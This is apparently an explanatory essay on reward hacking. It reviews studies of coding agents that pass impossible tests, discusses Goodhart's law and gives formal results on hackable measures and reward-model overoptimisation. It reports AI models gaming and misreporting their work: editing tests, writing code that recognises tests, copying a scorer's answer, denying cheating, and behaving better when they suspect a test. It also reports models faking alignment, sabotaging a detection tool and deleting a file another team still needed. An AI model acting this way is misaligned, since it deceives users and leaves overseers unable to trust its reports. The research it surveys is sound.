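The agents were able to edit the tests as well as read them, but their instructions prohibited editing. They had up to ten submissions, with feedback on failures. If a test contradicted the task, they were told to stop and explain the problem rather than change the code to pass the test. An agent that followed these instructions would pass nothing, so Zhong and colleagues treat the pass rate as a cheating rate.

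On the SWE-bench tasks with one-off changes, the cheating rates were 76 per cent for GPT-5, 70 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, 48 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39 per cent for OpenAI's o3. With conflicting tests, they were 54 per cent for GPT-5, 50 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 49 per cent for o3. Cheating was much rarer on the smaller problems, where GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off versions.

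The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. In one task, GPT-5 wrapped a value in an object that compares as equal to any string, so that two contradictory checks both passed. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 made a function count its calls and return a different answer the second time. Such code is hard to explain as a misunderstanding, because it has no use outside the test.

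Other passes are more ambiguous. One task asked for a fix that would make Django, a web framework, stop using an outdated setting, but the altered test passed only if that setting took priority. Opus 4.1 followed the test and cited backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misread the task. In ordinary projects, tests often specify the required behaviour more precisely than the description, so a programmer who trusted the test might make the same choice in good faith. The cheating rate probably includes some of these cases.

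### Wording, test access and a way to stop

Small changes to the instructions could greatly reduce cheating. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when told to implement the specification and pass all tests. No program could do both, but removing the instruction to pass all tests still left both rates above 85 per cent. The strictest version, which told the models to stop and explain any flawed test, lowered the rate to 1 per cent for GPT-5 and 33 per cent for o3. On the original problems, the prompts produced no statistically significant differences in performance.

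Strict wording helped less on the larger SWE-bench projects. There, GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of the conflicting tasks with strict instructions and 66 per cent with looser ones. For Opus 4.1 the figures were 50 and 55 per cent.

Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored most of the lost performance and prevented the agents from rewriting the tests, but an agent could still write code that recognised a particular test.

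In the main experiment, an agent could correctly report that a task was impossible, but the software kept returning the failed tests and asking for another attempt. In the most informative variation, Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by submitting a phrase that called for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and o3's fell from 49 to 12 per cent. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

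Much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 therefore depended on a set-up that gave them no honest way to finish. The same result also counts against them, because if GPT-5 could recognise most of these tasks as faulty once it could report them, ignorance does not explain why it cheated on so many before. Nor can a faulty set-up explain why Opus 4.1 seldom used the same option to report tasks.

### Newer models and misleading notes

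Cheating rates for 2026 models are lower but far from zero. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, ran five Claude models on 348 of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cheated on 28 to 30 per cent, and Fable 5 on 18 per cent. Opus 4.1 cheated on 50 per cent in the original study, but the comparison is rough because the newer models had longer to work.

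Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, examined 103 attempts by an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the LiveCodeBench version. The model cheated successfully in 42 of them. Adding a written list of principles against reward hacking to the prompt reduced the cheating without changing the faulty tests. So did limiting a pattern of internal activity associated with deciding to cheat whenever that pattern became too strong.

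Liang and colleagues also found that a model can learn to cheat from honest work. They gave each model ten small maintenance jobs in which the code was correct, the model could not edit it, and the test was out of date. The right repair was to update the test, and the models often recorded this as a general procedure in notes for later sessions. With those notes, Opus 4.8's cheating rate on ImpossibleBench rose from 29 to 74 per cent, while Fable 5's rose from 18 to 19 per cent.

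The researchers then reversed the situation, making the test right and the code broken. In one case, a permission check gave administrator rights to users with an unknown role. The models left the test able to detect this error in all 15 attempts without notes, but disabled it in 33 of 60 attempts with notes. In 30 of those 33, the rewritten test required that a user with an unknown role be able to delete things.

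The models could aim for a passing test in both conditions, so the measure cannot explain the difference. They had applied a lesson where it no longer held, much like the robot that learned to follow walls.

### What o3 answered when asked

Blame depends partly on what a model understands when it cheats. METR looked into this in 2025 with o3. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3 submitted code that searched the running software for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. The code also disabled a step needed to time the program properly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

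METR contrasts this with CoastRunners, where the agent steering the boat had no general knowledge of racing and so could not recognise that its behaviour was not what was intended. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the problem in the intended way, had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most of 20 attempts. When METR presented the task as a way to help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

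People who attempted METR's tasks earned money for high scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. But they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

o3's answer after the event shows that it could recognise the violation, but doesn't prove that it considered the user's intention while choosing. A comment in the code, which describes returning the scorer's answer as a "shortcut path", provides some evidence from closer to that moment. OpenAI also shared o3's private reasoning for 15 attempts that an automated classifier had ranked as most suspicious, and METR confirmed that the classifier had correctly found reasoning about reward hacking. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted. It may have treated those tasks as games in which finding a loophole was part of the challenge.

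Seeing more of the measure also seems to have made o3 more likely to cheat. It cheated in 0.7 per cent of attempts on METR's general set of software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on a set of research tasks where it could read the whole scoring function. The research tasks were also harder, so visibility may not be the only reason.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A denial is harder to interpret than an admission like o3's, because the model may be concealing what it did or may not recognise it as cheating.

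### A faulty test and a teammate's example

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, separated the effect of the measure from the effect of the agent more clearly. In 17 experiments, agents received a programming problem with one faulty test. They could submit correct code and fail that test, report the fault, or write code that passed by breaking an explicit rule. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

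Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone, but 33 per cent of those in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the gap to a sentence that only the teams had received, which said that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated. When agents working alone received it, 30 of 68 cheated, although the faulty test and the rule against exploiting it had not changed.

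A shared record then showed each agent what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The word "accepted" may act as permission, and the teammate's code also supplies a method that works. The experiments support both. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, so the label mattered. But many agents copied cheats that had never been approved. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

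Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, followed the rule and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. It had the same opportunity and encouragement to cheat, so the measure was not enough to make every agent cheat.

This does not mean that one company's models are generally more honest. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave models ten pieces of a teammate's code, many of which tricked the test software into reporting failures as passes. Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 85 per cent of its own submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17 per cent and GPT-5.5 in under 1 per cent. A model may avoid copying the trick because it cannot make it work, but that is unlikely to explain Opus 5.5's behaviour in Vaid's study, since the model identified the fault every time.

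Seeing a cheat could also affect later work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again when they moved to a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. The effect mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In a separate experiment with 256-agent networks, where no submission carried an "accepted" label, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem but nobody cheated on the second. The models' weights never changed, so the influence seems to have come mainly from what the agents had just read.

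### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

The statement that a model "did what it was scored on" can mean either that past scores shaped its behaviour or that it was trying to get a high score. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that the first does not imply the second.

The training loop described in the previous section uses the reward to make the model's past behaviour more or less likely. The model does not receive the reward as something to collect. According to Turner, training strengthens whatever internal process led to the rewarded behaviour, even if that process involved no thought of reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot may learn to notice rubbish and carry it to the bin. If it never thought about the button while doing so, training has given it no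 particular reason to want the button pressed, and it may ignore a chance to press the button itself.

METR's test of o3 undermines the simplest defence of a cheating model, because nobody was training o3 at the time and its score could not have brought it any reward. METR notes the lack of reward in a footnote, and treats the cheating as a habit that o3 learned when cheating was rewarded. On one METR task, the agent often tried to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available, as Gui's models later did. A habit would explain this better than accurate pursuit of the score would.

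Turner's argument is about what training tends to produce, and it does not rule out a model that pursues reward. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about tests and graders. If reasoning about how the grader works earns a model more reward, training will strengthen that reasoning too. Vaid's sentence about acceptance had the effect we would expect on a model that is trying to get its work accepted. It could equally have influenced a model that is trying to please the user and treats acceptance as a sign of what the user will tolerate. The cheating rates alone are not enough to distinguish these motives.

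### When cheating on tests spreads to other misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far a bad measure can change the model trained on it. They first taught a model about several ways to cheat on coding tests, either through invented documents added to its training data or through its prompt. One trick was to end the test program early, as OpenAI's model had done. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

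The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests of other misconduct, which the researchers had neither trained nor asked for. When they asked it simple questions, such as what its goals were, about half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims. When it worked as a coding agent on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 per cent of the time. After further safety training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still showed some of the misconduct when working as an agent.

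The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the prompt that presented cheating as acceptable in this setting, a method they call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of attempts, but the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. They argue that a model learns from human writing to associate forbidden cheating with other bad behaviour, so rewarding the cheating also strengthens the other behaviour. If the prompt permits cheating, it no longer breaks a rule, and the association has less effect.

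This is some of the best evidence for Turner's distinction between what is rewarded and what a model learns from the reward. The tests rewarded the same tricks in both versions, and the model used them almost every time, but one line of text permitting them made a large difference to what else it learned. The permission did not fix the measure, however, and a model that cheats on nearly every task is of little use as a programmer.

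The researchers supplied the tricks and picked vulnerable tasks, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often it does. Hu and colleagues reproduced the first step with the same kinds of trick on four smaller open models. Prompts that prohibited cheating during training delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. One model could still identify the tricks as reward hacking, yet it described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking. Forbidding cheating and then rewarding it in effect trains the model to disregard the prohibition.

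### Where the reports of less cheating come from

In early December 2026, news reports suggested that the problem was receding. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relayed a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, and asked whether reward hacking was coming to an end.

The finding comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests that the AI security company launched on 1 December. Its reward-hacking score is the share of attempts in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The test therefore covers careless or unauthorised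 shortcuts as well as attempts to fool a scorer.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 per cent. In between, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1 per cent each and Grok 4.7 at 50.9 per cent. These comparisons between companies' models support the claim that some cheat far less than their rivals, but they don't show that cheating has fallen over time.

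Better evidence of a fall comes from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which looks for unearned passes on benchmarks. It separates those that broke a rule from those it classes as neutral. These are its results for one attempt per task on SWE-bench Pro:

| Model | Tasks | Passes | Rule-breaking passes | Neutral unearned passes | Remaining passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
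| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92 |

Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5 but passed more than twice as many without breaking the rules. A buyer comparing pass rates would have preferred the model that broke the rules more often, as in the Qwen team's comparison of training with and without a monitor. Two OpenAI models passed all of their 104 tasks, which suggests that the tasks were not a random sample, so the rates may not hold for the whole benchmark. Fable 5.1 broke the rules in 4 of its 36 passes, a sample so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 25 per cent.

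The figures in the OpenAI rows rise before they fall, so part of the later improvement is a recovery from a peak. GPT-5.6 Sol was an unusually bad case in other tests too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that it had the highest cheating rate METR had recorded for any publicly tested model. METR's estimate of the length of task it could complete ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

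A model might also cheat less because it has learned to recognise tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a low cheating rate in an obvious test may overstate how well a model behaves elsewhere.

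Cheating has fallen sharply in some settings, but a model's rate depends heavily on the test. Opus 5.5 cheated in none of Vaid's 84 cases and in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's attempts, but it cheated about 30 per cent of the time on the benchmark that peralice and colleagues were developing. Fable 5.2 averaged about 10 per cent on that benchmark, and some of its cheating was easy to miss because it misreported the numbers its own code used.

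### Which facts would assign the fault

The measure is at fault to the extent that changing it alone stops the behaviour. GPT-5 on ImpossibleBench is close to such a case. Most of its cheating stopped once it had an honest way to finish, although its instructions and the faulty tests stayed almost the same. Adding Vaid's sentence about acceptance had the opposite effect, making a model that seldom cheated do so often.

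To show that training is at fault, one would need evidence that a model cheats where nothing currently rewards cheating, and that the same model trained differently does not. Anthropic's study comes closest, because the researchers controlled the training and varied one line of it. Comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence, because such models usually differ in many ways at once. For example, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found cheating rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent among 13 models on the same tasks, and the rates varied sharply with the style of post-training.

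An agent is at fault at the moment of choice only if it recognised that the shortcut would defeat the request and had an honest alternative that it knew the user would prefer. On the graphics task, o3 probably met both conditions. Its code described the shortcut, it disavowed the plan immediately afterwards, and it could have submitted a slower program that worked. Many of Vaid's agents are harder to judge. They broke an explicit rule, but their written reasoning often cited the record's acceptance as a reason to think the cheat was allowed. If that reasoning was sincere, they misjudged what the user would permit. The models that Liang and colleagues misled with old notes seem to have made a similar mistake.

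More than one of these faults can be present at once. Bad rewards may explain why o3 cheats, but the user still did not ask it to cheat. A fault in the agent also does not excuse the developers who trained it or the people who wrote the test.

A more decisive experiment would score an honest report of a faulty test the same as a pass, tell the agent so, and record its reasoning before it acts. If the agent understood the scoring and still cheated, it would gain nothing under the current measure, so the remaining explanations would be its training and its own choice.

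## What the cases share and where they differ

In each of the seven cases, an agent could score well without serving the designer's purpose:

| Case | Purpose | Measure | Best-scoring behaviour | What the measure left out | Could the agent alter the measuring instrument? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test generators | Tests that catch bugs | Tests compile, or pass on the current code | Empty tests, or tests that copy the code's output | Whether a test fails when the code is wrong | No, but it wrote the tests that had to pass |
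| Agents' pull requests | Lasting protection against mistakes | Test files are present and all checks pass | Tests that check little | Whether the tests check results | Yes, by rewriting or deleting tests |
| GenProg | A working program without the bug | Weighted count of tests passed | Deleting the faulty feature | Features that no test used | Sometimes: one variant deleted the file of correct output |
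| CoastRunners | Finishing the race quickly | Points for hitting targets | Circling in a lagoon | Finishing | No |
| Question-answering benchmarks | Right answers, and "I don't know" when unsure | One point per right answer | Always guessing | The harm of a wrong answer | No |
| Coding models in training | Skill at fixing bugs | Tests pass | Copying a leaked fix | How the model got the patch | Sometimes, by tampering with the test software |
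| ImpossibleBench | Following the task and reporting faulty tests | Altered tests pass | Editing the tests, or writing code that detects them | Obedience to the instructions | Yes, unless the tests were hidden or read-only |

In CoastRunners, the question-answering benchmarks and ImpossibleBench, the shortcut scores higher than good work, so an agent that gets better at scoring will serve the purpose less well. The shortcut does not have this advantage in every case.

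In GenProg's web server case, by contrast, a real repair would have scored as high as removing the feature. When good work can also reach the top score, a better-informed agent may do good work even if the measure stays the same. GPT-5, for example, wrote better tests once it had header files.

### Three sources of mismatch

A measure can omit something the designer wants, be checked only in unrepresentative conditions, or depend on something the agent can control. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two problems in software as the requirement gap and the model gap. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements they write down. The model gap is the difference between the real world and the conditions developers assume or simulate when they test.

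In the main example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent reported a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test, but its program regenerated the values instead of storing them. This worked because the benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern. Nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever its users give it (a requirement gap), and real users' values are not predictable (a model gap). Testing with unpredictable values would narrow the model gap but would not add the missing requirement.

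CoastRunners and the question-answering benchmarks both have a requirement gap. More races or more questions would not have helped, because finishing a race would still have earned no points and a wrong answer would still have lost none. The rule that generated tests need only compile has the same gap.

The leaked fixes in coding models' training are mainly a model gap. The training environment rewarded copying a fix from a later commit, a skill that is useless in real work because a user's new bug has no later commit to copy. When code is faulty, test generators that discard failing tests also rely on the false assumption that its current behaviour is correct.

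The third source is the agent's control over the score. Examples include the GenProg variant that deleted the file of correct output, the agents that changed expected values to match the code, and much of the cheating on ImpossibleBench. Krentsel and colleagues would treat this as a model gap, because the developer has wrongly assumed that the agent can't reach the scoring software. Separating it is still useful because the remedy is different. Better tests don't help if the agent can delete them, but making a file read-only can stop an agent from editing it even if nobody improves the requirements.

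An agent that writes its own tests can also weaken the evidence that its program works, without cheating. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) studied three small services and found that the programs were correct but the builder's tests missed some interactions between features. A second agent that started without the builder's notes detected more of 46 planted faults. Using another company's model for the second agent did not improve detection further, so the separate context mattered more than the choice of model in this study.

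Some failures do not fit neatly into either gap. Krentsel and colleagues add an evaluation gap, where a program breaks a written requirement but still passes the tests, and they don't count this as reward hacking. Many of the wrong patches on current coding benchmarks belong here, because the task description called for behaviour that no test checked. But the label depends on what counts as a written requirement. The GenProg patch that left gzip unable to decompress ordinary files exploited a requirement gap if the tests were the only requirements, and an evaluation gap if gzip's manual was also a requirement.

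Krentsel and colleagues argue that in a changing world, nobody can generally certify that the requirement and model gaps are closed. People often recognise a bad result more easily than they can state a rule against it in advance, and any fuller description of the world is still a model. Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions for narrow tasks, such as adding two 8-bit numbers. A circuit for this has only 65,536 possible input pairs, so a designer can state and check the correct sum for each. Even in an open system, a gap that nobody can prove closed may be small enough to do little harm.

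### Paying for the part that can be measured

Management researchers and economists studied goals that a performance measure leaves out long before coding agents existed. Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* collected examples from organisations, such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward research.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a formal explanation in 1991. Suppose an employee divides their time between two equally tiring tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, every hour moved to it raises the employee's pay without making the work more tiring, so they spend no time on the other. If both tasks are essential and the employee is willing to do some work without a bonus, a fixed wage can produce better results. Holmström and Milgrom's best-known example is paying teachers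 by their pupils' test scores, which may draw effort away from skills the tests do not cover.

A developer cannot copy the fixed wage in reinforcement learning, because training has nothing to reinforce if every attempt earns the same reward. The nearest equivalent is to limit the training so that the model keeps most of the behaviour it had already learned, for example from imitating good work.

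*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an agent keeps optimising a measure that omits some of what its owner values. In an invented example, a software team has 100 hours to divide between new features and maintenance. The value of each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so each additional hour adds less value. The measure counts only the hours spent on features.

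| Hours on features (the score) | Hours on maintenance | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 84 | 13.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 84 | 16 | 13.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Starting from the first row, moving an hour to features helps because features have had fewer hours, so the next hour is worth more there. Past 50 hours on features, moving another hour does harm. Past 84, the owner would have been better off leaving the team alone, even though the score is still rising.

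Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, everything the measure omits ends at its lowest possible level, because the agent could convert anything left over into a higher score. In this example, maintenance ends at zero hours.

They also show that the loss has no limit when two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns can ensure. Second, at least one good left out of the measure must be able to fall very far. In the example, maintenance hours cannot go below zero, so the owner never gets less than 10. If neglect could cause ever greater damage, the owner's outcome would have no such minimum.

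The theorem describes agents that trade one scarce good for another. It fits the boat, which had to divide its time between the lagoon and the course, better than it fits GenProg, which had no use for the resources it freed by deleting features.

One remedy is to prevent the agent from changing anything the measure omits, though this is hard when nobody has listed those things. Another is to revise the measure as conditions change. The team's owner could count features until work on them reaches 50 hours, and then either stop, or start counting maintenance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can guarantee improvement, but only if the agent does not waste resources and people can respond faster than it changes the world.

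A small error in a measure can do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a task in which reaching the real goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then wait a very long time before it can earn another. If the designer also gives the agent a twentieth of that reward for being at a point along the way, the agent earns more by staying there forever. The boat's targets had a similar effect.

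### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

People often summarise these problems as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's original observation, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes, was narrower. He wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

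| Kind | What breaks the link | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is partly luck, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck | The top model on a short quiz has probably made some lucky guesses |
| Extremal | The link holds in the usual range but fails for extreme scores | Human players earn points on the way to the finish, but the boat beat their scores by circling |
| Causal | Raising the score does not affect the purpose | Careful developers may write tests with both high coverage and good assertions, but adding coverage with `assert True` catches no wrong results |
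| Adversarial | An agent with different goals manipulates the score | A model edits the tests because it wants a pass and does not care if the program works |

The causal kind is easy to miss in data, because the measure may have predicted the goal well until someone acted on it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that when the link between a measure and a goal is not causal, changing one may not affect the other.

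Whether a case is the adversarial kind depends on the agent's goals, which are often uncertain. GenProg had no goals, although deleting the correct output had the same effect on its score as deliberate sabotage. It is unclear why o3 cheated. It is much easier to establish which files an agent could change than what it wanted.

These kinds differ in how much harm they can do. Suppose a score is true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Patches that score 10 points above the mean will then be, on average, only 5 points above it in true quality. The score overstates their advantage, but a higher score still indicates a better patch.

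The result can be worse if very large errors in the measure are fairly common. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and prove that the form depends on how often such errors occur. An agent with access to the scoring software could create such errors by overwriting its score to get a perfect mark for worthless work.

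### Whether reward hacking is inevitable

Skalse and colleagues call the ranking mismatch from the first section hackability. A measure is hackable if some change in the agent's policy would raise the measured reward while lowering the true reward. Their main theorem is that if the agent can choose any policy, including policies that act at random, a measure is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

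Random choice makes the condition much stricter, as an invented repair task shows:

| Behaviour | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the bug | 0 | 0 |
| Repair it partly | 1 | 2 |
| Repair it fully | 3 | 3 |
| Toss a coin between leaving it and a full repair | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The score ranks the first three behaviours correctly. But replacing the coin toss with a partial repair raises the score from 1.5 to 2 and lowers the true value from 1.5 to 1. To rule out all such reversals, the designer would have to give the partial repair a score of exactly 1, so that the scores match the spacing of the true values as well as their order.

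Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the agent considers only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness, because the agent can still vary the probabilities of its actions slightly in every direction.

The second half of their result is more hopeful. If the agent has a finite set of policies, there is always a non-constant measure that ranks them differently from the true reward without reversing the order of any pair. The proof gradually changes the true reward towards one that would reverse some pair. A pair must tie before it reverses, and at the first such tie the measure has not yet reversed any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this half needs a small correction, which excludes some very simple sets of policies. With only two policies, for example, a measure that distinguishes them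 must either agree with the true order or reverse it.

This guarantee is limited. For the three repair behaviours without the coin toss, a measure that gives 2 points to both partial and full repairs is unhackable, but an agent could get the top score and still leave half the bug in place. The theorem also shows only that a suitable measure exists, and designers may not find it.

The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but training may never make that change. Skalse and colleagues state that a hackable measure is far from guaranteed to be hacked. A reversal counts however small the loss, and even if avoiding the loss would require the agent to do something wonderful that the measure does not reward. Their example is a dishwashing agent that might solve climate change, which it is very unlikely to discover how to do while learning to wash dishes. Laidlaw and colleagues consider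 a standard that allows no reversals too restrictive to define a good proxy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the argument to the model gap, where an agent has the right reward but a wrong model of how the world responds to its actions. If the agent can vary its policy freely, the wrong model will reverse the order of some pair of policies unless it ranks them all correctly or rates them all as equally good. Here, even a finite set of policies does not guarantee a safe alternative. As with rewards, a reversal somewhere in the ranking does not mean the agent will act on it.

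*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a stronger case for inevitability. It argues that when an agent's objective is fixed and depends only on outcomes, a sufficiently capable agent will, under certain conditions, cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Among other conditions, the range of possible outcomes must be very wide, and skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal must be far worse than acting at random. In the paper's example of an agent that maintains software for an energy grid, an agent acting at random would struggle even to get a change accepted.

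The boat in CoastRunners had a flawed objective but very little power to do harm, so it does not test the paper's argument. The paper also proves that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can produce valuable results from the same imperfect objective. Its theorem therefore shows the danger of optimising a fixed measure without limit, but does not rule out using one with care.

### How far an imperfect measure helps

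In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested how far an imperfect measure can be optimised before it stops being useful. They studied reward models, which predict what answers people will prefer and supply the reward for training language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

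One method of optimisation was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The other was reinforcement learning. With both, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the gold score. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly errors in the proxy outweigh that gain.

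If α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented values), the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 5. Reaching the peak takes choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Reaching zero again would take about 200 billion, so in this example nobody would sample enough to lose the whole gain, though they could waste a lot of computing time by sampling past the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

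Larger proxy models and more comparisons both improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were little better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart effects, because optimisation produced answers unlike the proxy's training data. They thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial effects and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models. The experiment also cannot detect errors in the gold model, whose scores may differ from what people want.

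*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves well, with about half the error of a simple quadratic.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly as:

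√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence, which equals d² in Gao and colleagues' notation. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, so moving further from the original model stops helping once K exceeds log M. More data helps only slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range in their experiments, raises √log M by about 40 per cent.

The formula fitted their results closely, but log M without the square root did about as well for the smallest proxy models. The theory also predicts a plateau rather than a fall, because it assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the data, and optimising such a proxy harder does no harm on average. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore come from errors in real proxies.

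Nobody has fitted these curves to the seven cases, but the test generators' later rounds of repair and the Qwen team's training without a monitor show a similar pattern. In both, an imperfect measure was useful for a time. A developer could not have told from the score when to stop and would have needed a separate check, such as planted bugs or held-out tests.

### Reading a measure as evidence

An agent could also treat its measure as a clue to what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method in which a robot assumes that the designer chose a reward because it led to good behaviour in the setting the designer had in mind. The robot then infers which true goals would make that choice sensible.

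The probability that a designer with a given true goal would choose the stated reward is proportional to:

exp(β × average true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training)

Here β is the robot's confidence in the designer's skill. It is unrelated to the β in the overoptimisation curves. The robot uses Bayes' rule to combine this probability with its initial beliefs about the true goal.

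In the paper's example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The training maps contain no lava, so the designer never thinks to penalise it. The robot would have behaved the same way in training whether crossing lava was harmless or disastrous. The stated reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the robot's uncertainty about it should remain unchanged.

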